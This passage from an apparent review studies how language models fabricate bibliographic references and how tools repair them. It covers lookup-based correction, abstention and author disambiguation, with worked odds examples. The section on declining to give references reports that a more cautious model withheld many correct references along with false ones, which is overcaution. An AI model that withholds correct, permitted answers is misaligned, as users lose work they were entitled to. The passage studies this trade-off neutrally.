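Much of clibib's measured improvement was in details that help a reader find the paper. With two stages, accuracy rose by 22 points for issue numbers, 15 for DOIs and 13 for page numbers. With one stage, author accuracy rose by only 0.4 points.

The main scoring checked only the surname that the prompt had supplied, so it could hardly have shown a large improvement in author accuracy. Copying a publisher's record should also replace invented co-authors with real ones, but showing that would require comparing full author lists before and after the correction.

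clibib was also poor at repairing the rare references that described a different paper altogether. After the two-stage correction, 57.9% of references with one or two errors became fully correct, but only two of the 14 whole-record swaps did. Rao and Callison-Burch explain that a lookup can't help if the database lacks the intended paper. The instructions for the fourth step may have contributed too. If a draft describes the wrong paper and the program fetches the right one, the titles will differ, and the model is supposed to keep the draft. This rule protects a good draft from a bad record, but it also protects a bad draft from a good record.

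A system could avoid this by showing the user both papers whenever the titles disagree. It could also copy the record directly once someone has confirmed the paper. Szeider's results support copying, since his program produced no faulty entries for papers that the model had identified correctly. With Rao and Callison-Burch's two-stage method, 21.7% of references still had an error. The comparison favours Szeider's tool, because its answer key came from the database it copied. In his tests the model picked the record, although Rao and Callison-Burch describe his method as requiring the user to pick it by hand.

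The same approach can repair references already in a manuscript. *citecheck* (2026) presents a prototype that extracts references from a project's files, compares them with several databases and plans corrections. The prototype accounts for different versions of a work and uses set policies to decide which corrections to permit. These policies are useful because an automatic repair can itself cause a misattribution, for instance by replacing an invented reference with the most similar real paper. The citing author may never have read that paper, and its authors would receive credit for a claim they did not make.

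### Leaving a gap instead of a guess

A model can avoid some misattributions by declining to give a reference, but it may also withhold correct references. In the biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues, the cautious Claude Opus 4.8 gave at most about 12 fewer false references per 100 requests than Claude Opus 4.6, but at least 17 fewer fully correct ones. The models differ in other ways, so caution may not explain the whole difference.

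Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error would do. If a person checks every reference, the extra correct ones may be worth having. If a program puts references straight into a manuscript, a gap is safer because an author is more likely to notice it than a wrong name.

Ideally, a model would decline only when it is likely to be wrong. Szeider mentions a step toward this, a method by Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2024) that cut the share of false references by 20–30%. The method involves asking the model indirect questions about a reference, such as who wrote it, several times. If the answers conflict, the reference is probably false. This should catch guesses that vary between attempts, but it would miss an error if the model named the same wrong co-authors every time.

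When a model returns no reference, it may have failed to find the paper rather than withheld a doubtful answer. In Szeider's test, the web-only version returned nothing for 30% of the papers, yet only 40% of the references it did return were fully correct.

Leaving out individual fields is a less drastic option. In the clibib tests, GPT-5 and Claude tended to omit details in the two-stage design rather than make them up. Claude corrected 32.2% of its missing fields with two stages and 42.6% with one, so the two-stage design introduced fewer new errors but left more gaps. A missing page number is a minor nuisance if the DOI is right, and a program can fill it in later.

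A model that is unsure of a paper's co-authors could sensibly write only the first author's name and "et al." This should prevent many false credits, since models often get only the first author right. That benefit is an inference from the pattern of errors and would need testing. The real co-authors would also go unnamed until someone retrieved the full record. Suppressing the neurons linked to wrong author lists is not yet a substitute, since it left most lists wrong in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

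### Keeping namesakes apart

A program that has copied the right record can use it to identify the authors. Disambiguation research suggests keeping each author's identifier with the name, checking it against co-authors, affiliations and subjects, and retaining several candidate authors when the evidence is weak.

In a made-up example, a record lists a paper on thin films by W. Wang, H. Sato and M. Okafor. The database has two researchers called Wei Wang. The first has written 30 papers on superconductors, several of them with Sato. The second has written 90 papers on batteries and has never worked with Sato or Okafor. Based on the number of papers alone, the second Wang is three times as likely to be the author.

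Sato's name changes that. Perhaps 60% of the first Wang's papers include someone she has worked with before, while only 1% of the second Wang's papers happen to include one of the first Wang's colleagues. The odds that the first Wang wrote the paper are then

$$\frac{30}{90} \times \frac{0.60}{0.01} = 20,$$

or 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%. An affiliation that fits her would strengthen the case, but by less than it seems to, because people often publish with colleagues from the same institution. The co-authors must come from the copied record, because the model may have invented those in its draft.

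Now take a paper on thin films by W. Wang alone, with no affiliation. If the subject suits half of the first Wang's papers and a fifth of the second's, the odds are

$$\frac{30}{90} \times \frac{0.5}{0.2} \approx 0.83,$$

which gives the first Wang a probability of 45%. The program should keep both candidates and leave the author as "W. Wang". If a user asks who that is, the model should describe both people and explain that the record doesn't settle the matter. Picking the likelier one would be wrong nearly half the time, and the usual beneficiary would be whoever had published more.

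Researchers have tested parts of this method separately. Tuccari and colleagues' system can separate academics who share a name, but it starts from their full publication records. Worked examples in the prompt and debates between copies of a model helped models handle Wikipedia passages about namesakes. None of these tests used model-written references, so they don't show how much the full method would reduce misattribution.

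*mimeo*, which collects an expert's public work, already does part of this. It checks whether a name is ambiguous and prompts the user to choose before it gathers anything. MCP-DBLP and clibib solve a different problem by returning BibTeX entries. These normally list authors only by name, so even a perfect copy can leave the reader unsure which W. Wang it means.

Adding an ORCID iD or a database's author ID to each name would preserve that information when the record has it. A program should also store where the ID came from, because author profiles can mix several people and ORCID data contain errors. If OpenAlex later splits a profile that combined the two Wangs, the program could find and recheck every reference that relied on it.
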